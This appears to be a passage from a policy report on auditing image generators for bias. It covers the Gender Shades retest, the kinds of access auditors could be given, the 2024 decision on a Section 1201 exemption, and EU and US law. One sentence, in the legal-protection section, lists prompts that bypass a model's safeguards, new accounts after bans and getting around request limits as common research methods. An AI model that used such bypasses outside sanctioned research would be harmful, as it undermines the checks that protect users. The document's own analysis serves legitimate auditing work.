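| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies had released new versions by then. Darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results, saw the largest improvement, with error rates falling by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that the products improved on the test. Every photograph had a right answer, so the auditors didn't need a separate labeller for the output or have to argue about the correct share of women. They also hadn't given the companies their photographs, but the original paper contained enough information to rebuild the set, and IBM tested its product on a replica. Some of the gain could therefore reflect tuning to those particular photographs.

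The evidence that the audit *caused* the improvement is weaker but still fairly good. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and most auditors of image generators can't point to a similar response. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, did worse in 2018 than the companies it had named, which is consistent with naming having an effect. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't compare rates of improvement. The two companies may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point.

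The retest couldn't show which technical change had worked. The companies' statements implied that they had used more varied training data, but they may also have changed the algorithm or the training method. Better gender classification also didn't mean that face analysis in general had become fair. A 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

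Auditors of image generators can copy much of this procedure. They can test several named companies, privately notify each one and give it time to respond, then run the same prompts again on a fixed date. Raji and Buolamwini compare this to the way security researchers report software flaws. They think naming several companies helps because none wants to be the one that didn't respond.

Because the notice period lets a developer tune its product to the reported prompts, auditors should leave some prompts out of the report and use them in the retest. They should also include some companies that they don't name after the first round. If those companies' products improve as much as the named companies' products, the publicity probably didn't cause the improvement.

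### Arguments for deeper access

Weinmann and colleagues suggest that democracies could oblige AI companies to disclose their algorithms and training data. This would help researchers understand where a bias comes from, but it would be less useful for verifying a fix, since they cannot tell from the training data what share of the doctors in a generator's images will be women.

More modest kinds of access would answer that question better:

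| Access | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| A dated list of changes | Whether the shift began when the fix did |
| Rewritten prompts | Whether the fix works by changing the wording |
| A switch that turns the fix off | How much difference the fix makes |
| The old version, for a limited time | How much the whole product has changed |

The switch is the most valuable because it would let auditors test the new model without the fix. They could send each prompt twice, once with the fix on and once with it off, without seeing the model's weights, its training data or how the fix works.

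Developers' most familiar reply is that they have a commercial interest in secrecy. Raji and Buolamwini accept that companies have a business interest in keeping models and data private, but weigh it against the public's interest in fair treatment. In 2022, OpenAI refused to let New Scientist run its own tests of DALL·E 2's fix. Secrecy is a good argument against handing over the weights, but a weak one against providing a switch that turns the fix off, because the switch reveals only differences that customers would see anyway if the fix failed.

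Developers can also fairly object that an unfixed version would produce the images they are trying to prevent, and that keeping old models running costs money. A developer could limit access to the unfixed version to a few approved auditors for a few months, but it would be choosing its own examiners unless someone else approved them.

Companies also reply that outsiders get the measurement wrong. After *Gender Shades*, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, while the retest found 17.0%. The figures differed partly because IBM counted only results in which its program was at least 99% confident. Both ways of counting are defensible, since a customer could set the same threshold, but IBM's figure leaves out the hardest faces. Deeper access for auditors would make such disputes easier to resolve, because both sides could run the same test with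 the same settings.

### Legal protection for auditors

Auditing a product can break its terms of service, and the company can close the auditors' accounts or threaten to sue. In the US, auditors also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

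The government reviews exemptions to Section 1201 every three years. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would cover research into bias in generative AI and the sharing of methods for exposing it. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024) argued that people who study bias have less protection than those who study security flaws, and that this probably discourages research. NTIA (2024), a US agency that advises on communications policy, had broader concerns about software vendors that resist research into flaws in their products.

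The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the government refused it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, wrote that the problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from Section 1201. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, despite the refusal, three common research methods don't violate Section 1201 on their own in the Copyright Office's view: using prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on the number of requests. An auditor who requests "a doctor" 400 times usually needs none of these, so Section 1201 was probably never the main obstacle to ordinary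 bias audits. It matters more to researchers who want to break encryption to inspect a system.

For the reason Perlmutter gave, an exemption would have achieved little by itself. It would have protected auditors from one kind of lawsuit, but the company could still have closed their accounts. A promise from the developer not to ban or sue people who test in good faith would be more useful. Developers can reply that they need bans and request limits to stop misuse, and that someone checking whether a filter blocks sexualised images of women looks much like someone trying to make them. Auditors could meet that concern by registering in advance, but the developer would then know who is testing.

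The next review of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on ten proposed classes. Replies are due by March 2027.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no EU rule in force and no US federal rule appears to specifically require outsiders to test image generators for demographic bias.

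The EU's AI Act counts image generators as general-purpose AI, and its requirements depend partly on how people use them. Luna and colleagues classify police forensic images as high risk, images for news and health campaigns as limited risk, and images for teaching and art as minimal risk. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and control data quality, and expects providers of general-purpose models to reduce bias. But Luna and colleagues note that regulators offer only high-level guidance on how to audit for bias. A company could document its own bias tests without letting anyone else test its product.

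US federal guidance published between 2022 and 2024, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, recommends testing for bias but doesn't bind developers. A 2021 New York City law requires yearly bias audits, but only for automated tools that employers use to make decisions about job candidates and staff.

A US law that set demographic targets for generated images would probably raise constitutional problems. Mucher and colleagues explain that courts could treat such targets as compelled speech, in which the government forces a company to express a message. In 2024, a court objected to a California rule that required companies to assess whether their content might harm children. In 2025, another court declined to block a Texas rule that required platforms to describe how their algorithms provide content.

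Mucher and colleagues infer that requiring developers to publish measurements would have a better chance than regulating what their generators draw. They think the case is strongest in public purchasing, where a school district could compare several generators' output with local census data before buying one and decide for itself which differences mattered.
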